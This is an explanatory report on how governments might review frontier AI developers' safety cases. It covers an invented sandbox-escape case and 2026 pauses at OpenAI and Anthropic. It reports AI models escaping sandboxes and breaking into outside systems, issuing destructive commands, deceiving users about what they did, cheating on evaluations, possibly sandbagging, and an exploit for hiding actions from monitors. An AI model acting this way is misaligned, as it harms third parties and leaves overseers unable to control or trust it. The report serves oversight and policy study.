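# Government review of frontier AI developers' safety cases, and what keeps it substantive

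## What a safety case is and what it means to review one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting. The company that wants to run the system writes the case, usually before a major decision, and someone else examines it before the decision takes effect. Britain's nuclear industry first used the method formally in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the automotive, aerospace and healthcare industries later adopted it.

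Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been trying to apply the method to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In September 2026, one of those developers, OpenAI, proposed making safety documentation a requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage of training in which a model acts, receives a score and is adjusted to score higher. OpenAI conceded that a full safety case, to the standard expected in aviation or nuclear power, was for now an "aspirational north star".

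The developer that wants to go ahead also writes the safety case, which is why a government might want to review it. "Review" can mean anything from an official logging the document's arrival to a laboratory repeating the developer's tests with the power to halt the run. How much a government reviewer adds to the developer's own judgement depends largely on where its work falls in this range. Most of the arrangements for AI date from 2026 and were still changing that November.

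### The parts of a safety case

Much of the later work on AI safety cases starts from *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), which divides a safety case into four components: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence that the arguments are true, and a scope within which all of this holds. The scope includes assumptions, and if one fails, the developer has to prepare a new case.

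An invented example illustrates the parts of a safety case. A company called Larch stopped an RL run after its model used a misconfigured server to reach the internet from its sandbox, the sealed computing environment in which it trains. Larch has repaired the server and wants to resume the run.

| Part | Larch's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance that the model gets out of the sandbox unnoticed during the rest of the run is below 2 percent |
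| Argument | The model seldom tries to get out; a monitor catches most attempts, and staff halt the run before a caught attempt does harm; the sandbox holds against nearly all the others |
| Evidence | 3 escape attempts in 1,000 test tasks; the monitor caught 188 of 200 attempts that staff had planted; 400 deliberate attacks on the sandbox all failed |
| Stated setting | 10,000 further tasks on one isolated cluster, with no live internet and a fixed list of tools |
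| The case lapses if | Larch adds a tool, goes past 10,000 tasks, discovers an attempt that the monitor missed, or loses the monitor for more than an hour |

The argument derives Larch's claim from three test results. Three attempts per 1,000 tasks means about 30 over the rest of the run. The monitor misses 6 percent of them. For the sandbox, a common statistical rule of thumb is that if *n* trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, here 0.75 percent. Multiplying gives 30 × 0.06 × 0.0075 = 0.0135, or 1.35 percent, which is under Larch's limit.

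But each multiplication relies on something Larch did not measure. The model may behave differently in the run than in the tests. The calculation also treats an attempt that fools the monitor as no more likely than any other to beat the sandbox, when a capable model could well be good at both. A reader who saw only the evidence would miss these assumptions. Feakins and colleagues found a similar gap in a published template for AI safety cases, where the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

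The gap widens as the objective gets stricter. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit on acceptable risk of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. By the same rule of thumb, showing by observation alone that a system meets this limit would take about 30 million years without a failure. No test programme comes close to that, so the safety case has to rest almost entirely on reasoning.

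The arguments a developer can make depend on the model. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four categories. The first is that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to rely on inability for current systems and, as dangerous capabilities grow, to argue instead that safeguards work or that the model will not use those capabilities. Larch's model has already escaped once, so Larch can no longer argue inability, and the remaining arguments are harder to check.

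Larch also could not make its case by showing that it had followed its own safety policy. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case is about outcomes, so a developer that cites its policy must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable. They admit that little empirical evidence shows that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do, and that critics see them as a source of false assurance.

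### The decisions a safety case can support

A developer may have to justify starting, continuing, pausing or resuming a training run, letting its own staff and systems use the model (internal deployment), or releasing the model to the public. Buhl and colleagues use deployment as their main example and mention the start of training only as a further use, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case as covering a particular "training or deployment context". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers submit a structured case before a frontier training run begins, and suggests that the run might eventually need regulators' approval in advance.

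These decisions differ in what prompts a review. Starting, resuming and releasing are events, so a rule can tie a review to each of them. Continuing is what happens when nobody acts, so a review of it needs either a fixed date or a condition such as those in the last row of Larch's table. A developer hardly needs a safety case to pause, but deciding not to pause after a warning does call for one.

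By November 2026 OpenAI had built some of this into its internal process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. It names the company's own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board as the reviewers.

Feakins and colleagues would object to handling the decisions one at a time. In older industries, the safety case runs from the start of development until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and testing is one step among many. They think AI researchers have concentrated on justifying deployment once the model exists and have neglected the earlier stages. They would see Larch's case for resuming as one chapter of a longer document, and would expect it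 to explain how the server came to be misconfigured.

Outsiders are also worst placed to see that earlier part. Training happens inside a company's data centre, whereas after a release customers, academics and competitors can try the model and contradict its developer. Belfield noted in 2024 that until recently governments learned of new models only when a company announced them or chose to give notice. Outsiders can still learn of training after it has begun. OpenAI restarted training of its most advanced models on 1 October 2026 after a security overhaul and said so publicly on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone who relied on the announcement could not have objected until three weeks after training resumed.

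Company procedures written with the law in mind also tend to focus on external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies its risk assessment to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

A model in training is also technically difficult to review because it changes with every update, whereas a released model stays more or less fixed while people study it. A test result from Monday describes a version that the developer has replaced by Friday. The developer holds the evidence that would settle the matter (saved versions of the model, logs, and the monitor's alerts).

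### Four depths of review

Suppose Larch's case has a flaw. Staff planted their 200 escape attempts in a version of the model saved three weeks before the incident. The monitor works by reading the model's written reasoning, but the current version writes out less of it, and nobody at Larch has rerun the test.

In the shallowest review, the official confirms only that Larch filed a complete document before the restart, and Larch passes. This is worth something, because the government then knows that the run exists.

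One level down, the reviewer checks that Larch followed its process: whether staff ran the tests that company policy lists, whether the right people signed, and whether anyone recorded a dissent. Such a reviewer could also use OpenAI's September guidelines, under which several senior managers should examine the safety case and each should have a veto over the run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. Another possible standard is the US federal guidance that CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI models, published with two security agencies in October 2026. It advises developers to start or resume a run only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A reviewer who checked Larch against that advice would pass it again, because its leaders were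 satisfied.

A reviewer can go further and ask whether the decision was reasonable, by reading the argument itself and judging whether a competent developer could have reached Larch's conclusion from Larch's evidence. A careful reviewer finds the date of the tested version in an appendix and raises it. Larch replies that, in its experience, three weeks of training barely change what the monitor catches. The reviewer might find this answer weak and still accept it, since reasonable engineers could disagree. This kind of review is deferential, because it lets a reasonable decision stand even when the reviewer would have decided differently. A stricter reviewer would send the case back, so the outcome depends heavily on how broadly the reviewer interprets "reasonable". Neither reviewer can find out what the monitor catches now, because nobody has measured it yet.

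The deepest review answers the question again from scratch. The reviewer obtains the current version, plants 200 attempts of its own, and finds that the monitor catches 122, or 61 percent. The miss rate rises from 6 to 39 percent, and the same multiplication (30 × 0.39 × 0.0075) now gives almost 9 percent, more than four times Larch's own limit. The run stays paused until Larch has a better monitor.

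Deciding afresh may not always be the best choice for a government. It takes access to the model, computing power, time, and people as able as those at the developer, and Buhl and colleagues list the capacity to review among the main obstacles to using safety cases at all. The reviewer's own tests can also mislead, for instance if its planted attempts look nothing like what the model would really try. Belfield argued that sharing a risk assessment with government would add little to a developer's burden, since the company plans and checks such an expensive run anyway. That is plausible for the two shallower kinds of review, but much less so for one that holds up a run while outsiders repeat the tests.

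### Ratification and substantive review

Ratification is approval that the reviewer would have given whether or not the decision was sound. A review is substantive if its outcome depends on whether the decision is sound and it can change what the developer does.

Suppose, for illustration, that 90 of every 100 decisions to resume training are sound. If the reviewer approves all 100, an approved decision is 90 percent likely to be sound, the same as before the review. If the reviewer instead approves 95 percent of the sound decisions and 30 percent of the unsound ones, an approved decision is about 97 percent likely to be sound. This reviewer blocks seven of the ten unsound decisions but also holds up four or five sound ones. Arguments about how strict a reviewer should be are, in effect, about this tradeoff.

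Deeper reviews are often more substantive, but not always. A process check can be substantive if bad decisions mostly come from skipped steps, and even the highest-quality tests change nothing if the results arrive after the run has finished.

Ratification may still do some good. Buhl and colleagues expect that setting out an explicit argument will expose weaknesses in it. A developer may also write more carefully if it expects someone to read the case. But that benefit comes from the writing, and it probably fades once developers learn that no case ever fails. Feakins and colleagues use the established term "paper safety" for safety cases that have become a bureaucratic exercise in confirmation.

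A regulator that has approved every safety case may be a rubber stamp, or it may be so demanding that developers submit only sound cases. Its record of approvals can't show which, because it doesn't show how the regulator would have treated a bad case. Finding out requires examining the conditions under which the regulator works, and six questions cover most of them.

1. What could the reviewer see? Larch's flaw comes to light only with access to the current version of the model. Four outside organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 can receive saved versions of models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A summary by the developer would have shown them much less.
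2. Could the reviewer understand what it saw? Someone has to notice that the date in the appendix matters, and know how a monitor that reads reasoning can fail.
3. What standard did it apply? "Was this reasonable?" and "is this safe enough?" can produce opposite answers from the same file.
4. Who bore the burden of proof? Buhl and colleagues start from the assumption that a system is unsafe until its developer makes a convincing case. Under that rule the missing test counts against Larch. If the reviewer has to prove danger, the same missing test counts in Larch's favour.
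5. Could it stop the activity in time? The reviewer needs the power to say no and an answer before the run ends. It also matters what happens if a deadline passes without a decision, since Larch then either may proceed or must wait.
6. On whom did the reviewer depend? A body may rely on the developer for access, money or staff, or on a government that wants the model finished quickly, and in either case a refusal can cost the reviewer something that an approval does not.

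## OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses of 2026: decisions with no outside reviewer

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed some of their most advanced work on safety grounds. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when to start again, and neither needed a government's agreement. This account covers events up to 1 December 2026.

OpenAI had already been through one such cycle by July, with a model built to work alone for long periods. In one internal evaluation, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so it could post its results on a public website. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains how the company cut off staff access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that follows the model's whole course of action. The company then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved.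 The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity and restored limited access.

An outside reviewer might have graded the misses differently. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and only a timeout stopped the command from doing so. The replay also tested the safeguards against failures OpenAI already knew about, which are easier to catch than new ones.

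### From the Hugging Face breach to the August restart

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. OpenAI then halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and later let workloads back after assessing each one (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). On 7 August, it paused internal work on Astra, an unreleased model, until that work met stricter security controls (date from Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). OpenAI thought Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

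On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run, for a model after Astra, was still on hold. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told the reporter Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by thezvi).

The large run would wait while OpenAI trained at smaller scale, validated its safeguards and collected "more evidence of alignment". Help Net Security's report gave no figure for any of these conditions. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the stopped workloads would wait "as long as it takes", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed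 that Astra had reached the Critical level.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training reached the live internet by exploiting a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

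That pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it tightened security and set teams of AI agents to break out of the research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and OpenAI's own misconfigurations. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It also improved its ability to stop a run, and by November it had a central control that could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

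OpenAI made its case for resuming only in its 23 October announcement. The Tribune reported that the company had found no way onto the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that takes some effort, or an easy one that the monitors would detect. A reviewer would have to ask how much effort the next model could make and how quickly staff would respond to what the monitors detected.

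METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed part of OpenAI's system in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. The reviewers could publish the flaws they found, but OpenAI could train without waiting for them to confirm the fixes.

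In late September OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and pushed ahead without asking the user's permission. The interview, which thezvi quotes at length, is the main public evidence for the decision. Altman called the decision normal business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI set no condition for reviving the release, but it hopes to put the same base model through further RL and build later models from it. A reviewer would want to know whether the deception came from the base model or from the later training, because redoing that training would remove only deception that the training caused.

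Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now directs a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the company was right to take more time. But she said there is no settled science for these decisions, so companies are "kind of improvising" and each weighs the evidence a little differently (WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latest models, citing safety concerns*). Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order halting ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its guardrails. OpenAI answered that it was open to working with states on industry-wide policies.

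### Who approves a training run at OpenAI

OpenAI published its proposal for training safety cases in late September, a month after the large run had restarted. It leaves out internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. The technical part has three strands:

- **Alignment.** Developers check the training data with AI agents and by hand, and adjust the graders (the programs that score the model) so that exploiting a loophole costs the model points. Graders never see the model's written reasoning, because a model scored on its reasoning may learn to disguise it. Developers also track whether the model can tell that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the run.
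- **Containment.** Saved versions of the model from the run itself attack the sandbox, so that staff can find and close the gaps. Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions and alerts a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run stops automatically.

The automatic stop reverses the usual default: an unanswered alert halts the run, and someone has to decide to go on.

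Under the proposal, staff also record their dissents before the run in a "pre-mortem", where they suppose that it has gone wrong and explain why. The approvers with a veto are the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Senior managers in charge of the run answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, IT之家 reports. After an incident, the company investigates the cause, writes a post-mortem and discloses its findings.

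thezvi considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would extend the veto to the board and to ordinary technical staff. He would also count any attempt at a forbidden action as an incident, even one that the safeguards blocked. Larch's calculation in the previous section shows why that could matter: it started from three escape attempts per 1,000 tasks, and a company that recorded only successful escapes would have had no such number.

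The recorded dissents might be the most useful part of the file for a government reviewer, because they come from people who saw the evidence and had reason to object. But staff might write dissents more guardedly if they knew a regulator would read them. The three approvers all work for the company that wants the run. The research lead's performance appraisal would cover the safety case, but presumably also whether the run produced a good model.

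An OpenAI model must pass a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI wrote on 18 November that determinations in this review "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" makes it unclear which determinations either body sees.

The two bodies also have limited roles. OpenAI's risk policy is the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August it would rewrite. Under this version, the Safety Advisory Group consists of the company's own leaders and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and the board committee oversees those decisions. The executives who answer for the company's progress therefore also make the final decision on safeguards.

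OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal compliance, and explains there that its internal policy may define catastrophic risk differently and may go beyond what the law requires. A regulator who reads only that document might not find these decisions in it, and could miss the rule that a Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

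### Anthropic's course

Anthropic had once promised more. An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of three developers, including Anthropic, and found that they set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic's plan also provided for escalating high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's own governance bodies.

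In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a rule, a reviewer has to assess the competition as well as the model, and a developer can judge its own lead much more easily than an outsider can.

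Anthropic still paused some work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it reported that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data.) He also set out proposals for legislation, and Common Dreams (2026) quotes him as writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

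The company said that the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). That may be to its credit, since the purpose of a safety case is to act before something goes wrong. But outsiders don't know the original start date, so they can't confirm the six-week delay, and without an incident they have no particular fault to look for when pretraining begins. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, argued that people should judge Anthropic by its actions, referring mainly to its lobbying. Applying even that test to the delay would require access to the company's schedule and security work.

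### What a reviewer would have asked on 28 August

The August restart is a good test of what review would involve, because OpenAI had stated its conditions in advance. The table lists the questions a government reviewer would have faced, alongside what outsiders learned from the August announcement and its press coverage.

| Question | Could the public record answer it? |
|---|---|
| Which activity is resuming? | Partly: the largest planned RL run, for a model after Astra |
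| What had to be true first? | Partly: three kinds of evidence, with no pass mark reported |
| How did the model behave in the smaller runs? | No: OpenAI had promised to find out |
| Does the sandbox hold against a model this capable? | No: OpenAI had listed its defences, which is different from showing that they work |
| Would the monitor catch an attempt in time? | Partly: the time limits were public, the share of attempts caught was not |
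| Should the run meet the rules for a Critical model? | No: OpenAI had not yet settled the question even for Astra |
| Who approved the restart, and did anyone object? | No |
| What would stop the run again? | Partly: a serious alert that staff could not dismiss within 30 minutes |

Outsiders could not fully answer any of the eight questions. They knew most about procedures and least about results, so they could have checked whether OpenAI had a plan but not whether it had worked.

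Later disclosures fill in some of the missing information, but they give mixed evidence about the monitoring. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so a run could continue for about an hour. That would have been soon enough in the Hugging Face breach. When the company replayed the breach with its new monitoring, the alert came around 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. But this was again a replay of a known incident, and METR and Redwood's exploit suggests that a model might have hidden some of its actions from the monitor.

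The evidence on containment is worse. On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, a model in training escaped containment through a configuration error, and OpenAI's agents then found more ways out. The breach suggests that a reviewer who had commissioned an independent attack on the research environment in August would have had a fair chance of finding a weakness. It doesn't prove that restarting was unreasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time, and the model may not have come from the run that restarted in August.

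Whether such a finding should have kept the run on hold depends on the standard of review. Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, took OpenAI's position to be that RL must happen and the company will try to minimise incidents. He thought the public expects no RL until the developer can guarantee that training won't interfere with other people's systems. thezvi takes a position between these. He would accept some interference if the possible damage were well within what OpenAI could pay for and OpenAI did pay, but not if the damage had no clear limit. The August restart looks defensible by the first standard but fails the one Heelan attributes to the public. Applying thezvi's standard requires an estimate of the worst case, which a reviewer would have had to get from OpenAI or make itself.

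### Why a decision to pause also needs review

A pause is worth reviewing, even though stopping is the cautious choice, because "pause" can cover very different amounts of work, and outsiders had trouble working out what had stopped. After the August announcement, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Astra workloads would stay paused until OpenAI had fully migrated them to meet the new security standard. Help Net Security reported that some Astra training already met it. In September, the host of the broadcast carried by WBOI said that OpenAI had paused training of the model whose release it was delaying. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models. A reviewer would need a list of runs, clusters and uses, showing which had stopped.

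Exceptions to a pause raise a harder problem, because some of the excepted work is the reason for pausing. In September OpenAI stopped its most capable models after one reached the internet, then had AI agents try to do the same, and some succeeded. The exercise found real flaws that a total halt would have left in place, but it was also risky and needed its own rules on which models took part, what they could reach once outside and who monitored them. In August OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work into the secured environments. This also seems sensible, though a developer could describe a good deal of ordinary research as safety or alignment work.

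The conditions for resuming matter most, since whoever writes them largely decides when the pause will end. If a developer sets a measurable condition at the start, a reviewer can later check whether it has been met. If the developer promises only to gather "more evidence," it alone decides when it has enough. A fixed period such as six weeks is easy to verify once the start date is known, but it can run out with the problem unsolved. Pausing also takes money and time. InfoCom reports that OpenAI said its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. The pressure to resume grows as a pause goes on, which is a reason to set the conditions early and put someone outside the developer in charge of them.

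Reviewing pauses could discourage developers from pausing. If stopping a run triggered a review, a developer might call the next pause "maintenance" or keep going. A rule could reduce that risk by letting developers stop without permission and requiring the reviewer's consent only for the restart. The developer would have a few days to file the pause's scope, exceptions and conditions. For the September pause, OpenAI would have filed in the last week of September, and the reviewer would have had about a week to test the repairs made during the pause and decide on the restart before 1 October.

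## Outside reviews of Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety arguments

By December 2026, outside researchers had published detailed reviews of safety arguments from Google DeepMind and Anthropic. None of the reviewers worked for a government or could delay a model's release, but their reviews give some idea of what a government body would find in such arguments, how much access it would need and how long the work would take.

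### The review of DeepMind's case

DeepMind published its safety case in a 2025 paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues. The case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had such aims. It argued that a model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

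Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people worked from public documents for about a day a week each over three months, or roughly four person-months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the two sides did not exchange questions and answers in between.

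Each reviewer first read the case alone, so that the group would not settle too early on a shared view. They then listed ways the model could do harm and looked for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn the conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the authors' natural wish to show that it was safe.

The reviewers had trouble with the main claim because DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". In another paper, DeepMind had left it to society to set the threshold. The reviewers had to set their own: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

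The reviewers also could not tell what system the case covered. The case did not specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and the software around it. "Internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. A model that helps a research team can do much less damage than one that edits code for billions of phones.

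DeepMind set only a loose time limit on its safety case. The case was supposed to cover "immediate successors" within four months, and no test result would end that coverage sooner. The reviewers found this worrying because DeepMind was meanwhile working to make its models better at planning and at understanding people, two abilities that stealth draws on.

The most important gap was in the premise about stealth. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to sabotage it. DeepMind said "threat modelling and examples" supported this premise, but Barrett and colleagues found neither in the paper and called the premise an intuitive analogy.

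They offered two counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In each case, one bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone having to hide it.

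Only CrowdStrike counts as severe harm by the reviewers' definition, because Knight Capital's loss was below their $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were also accidents, while DeepMind's premise is about sabotage. But a saboteur could presumably submit a similar change and let everyone take it for a mistake, which wouldn't require exceptional stealth. DeepMind's best reply would be that its model has no access to systems where one change can do so much damage. That may be true, but the safety case doesn't describe the model's access, so readers can't check.

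The reviewers were less critical of the test results. They thought the results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test.

It is unclear how much of this counts against DeepMind's decision to deploy, because Barrett and colleagues said they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make that decision or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. They also praised it as unusually explicit about its structure and possible weaknesses, and this openness gave them more to criticise.

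Their recommendations follow from these gaps. A developer should give reviewers its hazard analysis, describe the system and its surroundings, and state which decision the case supports, how it defines the harm, how long the case remains valid and which parts it considers weakest. Reviewers should list the dangers themselves before they see the developer's list, because reading that list first makes it harder to notice what is missing. If evidence has to stay confidential, the developer should disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outsiders.

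Many of the problems were visible when the team first read the case. Barrett and colleagues write that with closer contact, they could have rejected it early and asked for the missing documents instead of spending weeks reconstructing them. A government reviewer with the power to demand documents could avoid that work.

### What METR found with more access

Anthropic's risk reports serve much the same purpose as safety cases. METR has reviewed them since October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied the full report, including five passages it had cut from the public version. It also shared a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions.

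METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it did not accept all of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that its alignment tests found no dangerous goals and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. METR was "uncertain" about the second claim because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. METR had also seen bad behaviour that the tests missed. Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs of METR's own tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, although METR had not checked the two models in exactly the same way.

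Anthropic privately told METR that there were methodological problems with one of its experiments, which tested whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about errors in Anthropic's other experiments. A reviewer with only the public report could not have made either adjustment.

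METR also noticed that the 2026 report omitted an assumption the 2025 pilot report had relied on, that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. A model might have more opportunity for sabotage at another developer, and METR asked for the assumption to be restored. A reviewer who sees only one report would probably miss this kind of change.

Anthropic revised its draft report after reading METR's draft review. METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones, but its overall conclusion stayed the same. The changes METR recorded were to the report's arguments and wording. Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks, so the review came too late to affect the decision to release it.

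#### The survey of 16 employees

The next review examined Anthropic's argument that there was little risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D). Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 staff. It reported that none of them thought the model could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Persistent questioning during the review revealed that five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and that Anthropic had then followed up with them individually.

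In March, METR understood that all five had changed their answers. Before METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May, Anthropic disclosed that one of them had never directly answered the question. METR objected to the claim that "none" believed the model met the threshold and expected Anthropic to correct it.

A more basic flaw in the survey was that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have chosen this option, and Anthropic could have reported the result in the same words. METR suggested adding an option below 1 percent, or letting people write any number.

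METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's original evidence. If the developer bears the burden of proof, a regulator would reject the safety case on such a finding, and Anthropic would have to write a better one. A regulator that only needs to be satisfied that the model is safe would accept the case, because the reviewer supplied the missing evidence.

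A lack of reported incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. In March, METR drew some reassurance from Opus 4.6 having been in public use without major incidents. But in January, an early version of the model had broken into another organisation's real systems during a misconfigured cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company discovered this only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Its own scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. The discovery doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use, but Anthropic already had the transcripts when METR made it.

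#### The August 2026 report

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August report with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

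METR had about 11 weeks to review the automated R&D section of Anthropic's risk report, with access to internal data and interviews with staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also concluded that the public report understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Readers can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's view of the risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.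 His concern about publication is reasonable, but it would not apply to a government reviewer who kept the material secret.

Anthropic's reports seem to have improved. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation, on the contents page, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which is close to METR's main complaint in March. Anthropic also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But the models had changed too, so it is hard to know how much of this to credit to METR.

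### Embedded evaluators

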